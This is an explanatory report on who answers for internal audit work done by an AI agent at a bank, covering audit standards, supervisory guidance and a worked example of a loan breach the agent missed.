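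The series of checkers has to end with a person who compares loan files with the ledger and the policy without seeing any agent's answer. That person shares no model, tools or platform with the agents, though they may all fail on an illegible memo. At the imaginary bank, the audit committee could appoint an assessor who picks 30 of the passed loans and asks for the complete files.

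## Who answers for audit work done by an agent

An outside assessor who retests 30 of the loans the agent passed can answer for those 30, but someone at the bank still has to answer for the other 9,580 and for the report that relies on them.

Different people can do audit work, be responsible for it, be answerable for it and be liable for it. The auditor who reads a loan file does the work. The person who has to make sure the auditor reads it properly is responsible for it. People are answerable if someone with authority can demand an explanation from them and act on the answer, for example by cutting a bonus. A person or the bank is legally liable if a court or public authority can make them pay.

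A junior auditor who tests 60 loans does the work, is responsible for doing it carefully, and answers to the lead auditor. An agent that tests 10,000 only does the work, so the bank has to divide the rest among people. For the loan test, a sensible division would be:

| | Part in the loan test | Answers for | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads files, drafts results | Nothing | Nobody |
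| Agent's manager | Maintains the instructions, starts the runs | Running the approved test | Lead auditor |
| Lead auditor | Reviews results, writes findings | Evidence that supports the findings | Chief audit executive |
| Chief audit executive | Approves the programme and the report | The conclusion, and the decision to use an agent | Audit committee |
| Audit committee | Oversees internal audit, approves its budget | Having an audit function that works | The full board and the supervisor |
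| Technology owner | Runs the platform | Access limits, logs, working tools | The bank's management |
| Vendor | Supplies the model or the agent | What the contract promises | The bank |

The technology owner and the vendor answer for less than their influence on the results would suggest. If the platform's scanning tool drops page 88 of loan 7904 and causes an error in the audit report, the technology owner has to explain the fault, but the audit committee will ask the chief audit executive about the error.

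### The argument for an accountability gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to predict what it will do, which makes it unfair to hold them responsible. For an audit agent, the argument could run as follows:

1. Someone must answer for every audit conclusion.
2. An agent cannot answer for one.
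3. A person can fairly answer only for what they could have checked.
4. Nobody can check everything an agent does in a test of 10,000 loans.

It seems to follow that for some audit conclusions, nobody can fairly answer, although somebody must.

An agent cannot answer for its work, because it has nothing to lose and its explanations may be wrong. A vendor could set up a fund that compensates the bank whenever the agent makes a mistake, but the audit committee would still have nobody to question.

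Whether someone must answer for every conclusion depends on what counts as a conclusion. The IIA makes the chief audit executive responsible for every audit and for the significant professional judgements made in it. The agent's pass on loan 0218 is one of thousands of pieces of evidence and hardly a significant judgement, so no one needs to answer for it separately as long as someone answers for how often such passes are wrong. Exceptions are different because each is an accusation against an officer, but auditors review all of them.

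Nobody can check every loan, either. Checking 10,000 loans at 2.5 hours each would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 17 auditors. When auditors tested a sample of 60, they left the other 9,940 unchecked, but few people would have said that nobody was answerable for the audit. In their report, the auditors claimed only to have tested 60 loans and drawn an inference about the rest.

An audit department can easily claim too much when an agent did the testing. "We tested all 10,000 loans" suggests that a person answers for each result. A person could answer for the whole statement if the department wrote instead that an agent tested 10,000 loans, that auditors reviewed every exception and 300 randomly chosen passes, and that fewer than about 1% of the passes are likely to be wrong.

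The weakest premise is that people can fairly answer only for what they could have checked. An auditor could have checked any one of the 10,000 loans, but not all of them. If being able to check any one is enough, the chief audit executive can answer for every loan the agent passed, which seems harsh when nothing distinguished the bad ones. If the auditor must have had time to check all of them, no head of a large department could answer for its work, even if people did all of it.

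A fairer condition for holding someone responsible is that they could have found out how often the agent makes mistakes and had the power to act on it. The chief audit executive would then answer for the system of checks: the planted errors, sample size, rules for stopping a run and wording of the report. The Basel Committee takes a similar view of human auditors, who must apply the care of a "reasonably prudent and competent professional" but need not be infallible.

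In the UK, a senior manager's liability also depends on the precautions they took. Under the Senior Managers Regime, regulators must approve the head of internal audit at larger banks. If the bank breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A person should answer for a system only if they had a say in it. Suppose the bank buys the agent, cuts the audit team from 20 people to 8, and leaves 40 hours for a review that needs 148. If the chief audit executive signs the report anyway, the bank can blame the executive for errors even though nobody can vouch for the results. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails.

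If the department lacks the people or money to carry out its plan, the IIA requires the chief audit executive to tell the board and senior management what the effect will be. Once the chief audit executive has clearly warned the board in writing that 40 hours is not enough, the board shares the responsibility for going ahead. A chief audit executive who gave no such warning can hardly complain later about the lack of time.

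Even a well-run system of checks leaves some mistakes that no one can fully answer for. Auditors can measure how often the agent makes the kinds of mistake they expected, and someone can answer for that rate. If the agent makes a kind of mistake nobody expected, people can at most explain why it was reasonable not to expect it. This is also true of human auditors' mistakes, but an agent can repeat the same mistake across thousands of files in a night.

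### Outsourced audit and the vendor's part

Banks already answer for audit work that other firms do for them. The Basel Committee holds the board ultimately responsible for internal audit, whether or not the bank outsources any of it. The Federal Reserve's *Supplemental Policy Statement on the Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing* (SR 13-1, 2013) applies the same principle to US institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. Under it, a bank cannot delegate responsibility for its controls to a third party, and its audit committee should keep ownership of the audit function.

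This settles who must answer to the supervisor if an agent gets something wrong, but it helps less in deciding whether that person can explain the work well. An accounting firm that tests loans for a bank sends qualified people who can explain their reasoning and have a professional reputation to protect. A company that supplies a language model has usually never seen the bank's lending policy, and may not know that anyone is using the model for an audit.

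Using an agent may not count as outsourcing. The Basel Committee defines outsourcing in internal audit as engaging experts from outside the bank, and a software licence fits that definition poorly. The Committee also recommends that large banks use their own staff and outsource only particular activities, on a limited basis. A bank whose agent ran most of its audit tests might comply with the wording of that recommendation but would lose much of what it protects.

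The IIA's advice on relying on other providers' assurance work is a closer fit. The chief audit executive should consider the provider's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, relevant experience and care, and whether its findings rest on sufficient evidence. According to Wolters Kluwer (2024), the chief audit executive must also document the basis for relying on the work and remains responsible for the conclusions. For an agent, results from tests on the bank's own files would have to replace experience and qualifications.

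How much help the bank gets from the vendor depends on the contract. For outsourced audit, SR 13-1 calls for a written contract that covers working papers and confidential information, and for a contingency plan if the bank relies heavily on the provider. A contract for an audit agent should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, keep the old version available for a while, and help investigate failures.

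It probably won't cover much of a large loss. Software suppliers commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer has paid over some period. If the cap were one year's fee of €60,000, a bank that lost €1 million would recover at most 6% of it. Insurance may not cover the rest. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps. (The percentage means little without the number of lawsuits in 2021, but the gaps are worth asking an insurer about.)

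### What existing standards and guidance require

The IIA's 2024 standards took effect on 9 January 2025, according to the Chartered IIA's *New IPPF and global internal audit standards*. They are professional standards rather than law, but bank supervisors encourage auditors to follow them. Their requirements on supervision, technology and documentation do not mention AI agents, but they apply to audit work whether a person or an agent does it.

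Under these requirements, the chief audit executive or a supervisor must confirm that the working papers support the findings, and the department must keep evidence of this. The chief audit executive can delegate supervision but not the ultimate responsibility for it, and must review and approve the documentation and the final report. For this review, it makes more sense to examine the design of the test, the measured error rates and the results of the human review than to read all 10,000 rows of the agent's working paper, which would take 28 hours at ten seconds per row and reveal very little.

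Under the rules on technology, the chief audit executive must train auditors to use new technology, work with the bank's technology and security teams to install it properly, and tell the board how its limitations affect the audit function. An agent's tendency to miss exceptions is surely such a limitation, so a chief audit executive who knows that the agent missed 5 of 100 planted errors should tell the board, even though no rule mentions planted errors.

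The IIA also recommends that working papers name the people who performed and supervised the work. If only a digital employee is listed as having performed it, a later reader has no one to ask about how it was done. The department should record the name of the auditor who started the run as well as the agent's version.

IIA Belgium's *Topical Requirements for internal auditing* (2026) explains that some of the IIA's other rules are mandatory only when their subject comes up in an audit. A rule like this about AI would cover how auditors examine the bank's AI, not how they use AI to do their own work.

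The Basel Committee's current chapter on internal audit, published on 1 January 2026, takes much of its content from 2012 guidance and does not mention AI. The Committee checks whether countries have adopted its standards, but not guidelines such as this one. Under the chapter, objectivity requires that auditors "do not subordinate their judgement on audit matters to others". An auditor who accepts an agent's severity ratings without thinking about them is arguably doing that.

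SR 13-1 is also still current. The Federal Reserve revised it in October 2025 to remove references to reputational risk, and includes it in a June 2026 version of its list of current guidance, *Supervisory Policy and Guidance Topics*. SR 13-1 does not mention AI agents either. Its closest recommendation is to use computer-assisted audit techniques for continuous monitoring.

SR 13-1 is stricter than the other two in calling for an experienced audit manager to carry out a "comprehensive supervisory review" of all audit work. Read literally, that could mean reviewing every loan the agent tested. But the Federal Reserve lists the audit programme, the detailed procedures, the sampling methods, the working papers and the findings as things to review, so a bank could reasonably argue that a manager may review the test as a whole and a sample of its results. The bank would be wise to ask its examiners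 before relying on that argument.

### AI agents in supervisors' rules and guidance

Supervisors in different countries have mostly dealt with AI agents through guidance and consultation. The binding laws that matter most for audit agents concern responsibility and apply whatever technology the bank uses.

| Place | Text | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Model risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance | Models, but not generative or agentic AI |
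| United States | OCC framework, November 2026 | Guidance for examiners | Banks' use of AI, including agents |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act, applied from January 2025 | Binding | Technology risk, including outside suppliers |
| United Kingdom | Senior Managers Regime | Binding | Named managers' responsibilities |
| Singapore | Proposed guidelines on AI risk, November 2025 | Consultation | AI in financial firms, including agents |
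| China | Action plan on digital finance, 2024 | Policy plan | Development of digital finance |
| Russia | Code of ethics for AI in finance, July 2025 | Recommendation | Development and use of AI in finance |

In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, replaced their older US guidance on models with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks were starting to use agents, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, the OCC explained, they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's blog post, lets banks choose controls for such systems through their own risk management.

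The guidance would have had limited force even if it had covered agents. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, and the agencies planned to ask the public for information about agentic AI. The OCC's November framework has since suggested ways for its examiners to think about controls, but it does not bind banks.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act keeps banks fully responsible for their legal obligations when they use outside technology services, so a bank cannot excuse a failed audit test by blaming its model supplier. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Banks Are Embracing AI*, reports that European and US regulators are now scrutinising banks' AI agents, their security and their ability to recover from serious disruptions. In the UK, where the Senior Managers Regime already makes a named person responsible, senior officials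 have put more weight on overall accountability than on having a human in the loop.

China has encouraged banks to adopt AI quickly while managing the risks. Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in China’s Banking Sector*, contrasts this "develop first" approach with the EU's emphasis on regulating first. Lin recommends that regulators begin with principles and codes, turn them into practical guidelines through pilot programmes, and eventually make binding rules on AI risk. Judging by this proposal, China appears to have had no such binding rules specifically for banks in early 2026.

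The Bank of Russia also prefers recommendations. Its consultation paper on AI in finance, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act without constant human control. The bank plans to monitor whether financial firms follow its code of ethics and to collect examples of good practice. The paper also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agentic AI really do. An audit department that buys an "agent" should therefore check whether it really is one before deciding how to supervise it.

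None of this gives audit departments much specific help. The Russian paper illustrates agents with an investigation of suspicious payments and a personal banking assistant, and the US model guidance excludes all agents, including those used for audit. The general rules make the bank answerable for an audit agent's work, but they do not specify how many of the loans an agent has passed should be checked by a person.

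### Why more depends on internal audit in the United States

US supervisors now rely more on internal auditors, so an audit agent's mistakes could be more serious. When examiners find an important weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix it. Federal Reserve examiners used to test many of these fixes themselves before closing the matter.

Guynn and Williams (2026), who run the Federal Reserve's supervision division, told its examiners in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* to stop duplicating internal audit's work. Examiners should assess internal audit's validation of a fix and rely on it if it is satisfactory. They may validate the fix themselves only if internal audit is ineffective, does not exist or has not validated it. They should not test whether the fix lasts, but if it later fails, they can issue a new demand or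 take stronger action.

Internal audit still has to test whether a fix lasts, because SR 13-1 calls for testing over an appropriate period. If an agent does that testing and wrongly accepts some documents as approvals, the examiners may close the matter based on its results. Nobody else would routinely test the repaired control, so the mistake might be discovered only after a loss.

There are good reasons for the change. The Federal Reserve OIG (2026), the central bank's internal watchdog, found that supervisors closed some findings several months after banks submitted evidence of their fixes, mainly because staff waited for the next annual review, in which they compare several banks. Duplicate testing also takes examiners away from more serious risks.

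The new approach also rewards banks for finding their own problems. If a bank identifies a weakness itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, Guynn and Williams want examiners to presume that a non-binding observation is enough. A bank whose agent tests every loan should find more weaknesses early, so it would benefit from this presumption. *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the principles favour supervised institutions on balance.

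In March 2026, Xiao reported risk managers' fears that the growing reliance on auditors could compromise the auditors' independence. Forvis Mazars (2025), an accounting firm, expects tension when auditors and supervisors reach different conclusions about a fix. Managers also have more reason to pressure auditors if an auditor's approval can get a supervisor's demand lifted. An agent that can rerun a test overnight under slightly different definitions would make it easier for auditors to give in to that pressure.

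The OCC and the FDIC have moved in a similar direction with a binding rule that took effect on 2 November 2026. According to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, be likely to do so if it continues, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The OCC (2026) explains that the agencies will prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, processes and documentation.

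Poor records of an audit agent's work would rarely reach that threshold by themselves, so the audit committee may be the only body outside the audit department that asks to see the records. The Basel Committee already warns audit committees not to assume that internal audit works well just because the supervisor has found nothing wrong with it.

### A missed breach and the records it calls for

Suppose the imaginary bank lent a property developer €1.8 million in three stages of €600,000, and paid out the first stage in the year the agent tested. The file for this loan, number 5512, contains a signed memo from a senior officer whose limit was high enough to approve it. She wrote that she supported the application subject to a new valuation. Nobody commissioned the valuation or approved the loan. The agent mistook the memo for an approval and passed the loan.

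The bank paid the remaining €1.2 million after the audit report came out. A year later the developer went bankrupt, and the bank lost €1.1 million. The audit committee wants to know what happened.

| Who | What they have to explain | Record they need |
|---|---|---|
| Head of business lending | Why the money went out without an approval | Loan file and payment system log |
| Agent's manager | What rule the agent applied | Each version of the instructions, and who approved it |
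| Lead auditor | Why the review did not catch the mistake | List of files reviewed, and results on planted errors |
| Chief audit executive | Why the report relied on the agent | Approved programme, evidence seen before signing, final report |
| Audit committee | What it knew about the agent's limits | Its own papers and minutes |
| Technology owner | Whether the model received the whole file | Tool calls and page text |
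| Vendor | Whether the model had changed | Contract and notices of changes |

The head of business lending bears the most responsibility, because the lending department broke the rule and the agent only failed to notice. The bank had paid out the first €600,000 before the audit began, so catching the exception could only have prevented the other €1.2 million in payments, and only if the lending department had stopped them when told.

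Suppose the logs show that the agent received the whole memo and that the vendor had not changed the model. Then the instructions are part of the problem. They required an approval to have a name, a date and a signature, which the memo had, but did not require the officer to approve the loan without conditions. The agent's manager wrote this definition of an approval, and the chief audit executive approved it.

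After correcting the definition, the auditors rerun the test and find 14 more loans that the agent passed because of similar memos. The lead auditor had checked 300 of the 9,610 passes at random. The chance that this sample included loan 5512 was about 3%, and the chance that it included at least one of the 15 was

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{300}{9610}\right)^{15} \approx 0.38$$

so the lead auditor could have done the review perfectly well and still found nothing.

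The choice of planted errors is harder to defend. The agent caught all 100, but none of them replaced an approval with a supportive memo. A model had already made a similar mistake in a published accounting test, and an experienced loan officer would probably have suggested including such a case. The lead auditor should have to explain why nobody did, although leaving it out is a much smaller failing than paying out €1.8 million without approval.

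The chief audit executive's responsibility depends largely on what they told the committee in the report. If they said that every loan had passed a reliable test, they have to explain why they said so. If they gave the agent's measured error rates and described the limits of the review, the committee knew that some exceptions had probably got through and chose to accept that. The committee's minutes should show whether anyone asked about it.

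The report may also need correcting. Under the IIA's standards, if a report contains a significant error, the chief audit executive must promptly send corrected information to everyone who received it. The chief audit executive agrees the criteria for significance with the board. The 15 missed exceptions add only about a tenth to the 140 already in the working paper, but one of them preceded a loss of €1.1 million, and the corrected result may change what the lending department has to repair. The chief audit executive should also find the cause and prevent a repeat, in this case by changing the definition and adding supportive memos to the planted errors.

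After a loss like this, the Federal Reserve expects management to analyse what went wrong and internal audit to evaluate that analysis. Internal audit may also do its own analysis, including a review of its own methods. Here, internal audit would be judging an account of its own failure, so the audit committee should ask someone outside the department to examine the agent's role.

The bank bears the loss. The vendor probably owes nothing, because the model worked as the contract described. If the vendor had replaced the model without the notice the contract required, the bank might have a claim, but the bank would still have to answer to its supervisor. At a large US bank, a loss of €1.1 million would probably not meet the Federal Reserve's test of significant harm to the bank's financial condition. Examiners might therefore make only a non-binding observation, unless the 15 loans pointed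 to a much larger problem.

If a human auditor had accepted the memo, the lead auditor could have asked why. The agent's explanation would be much weaker evidence than a person's, but the auditors can test the agent directly. They can give the same file to the same version 20 times, then remove the signature or the words of support and see which change makes it stop passing the loan. This is possible only if the vendor still offers that version.
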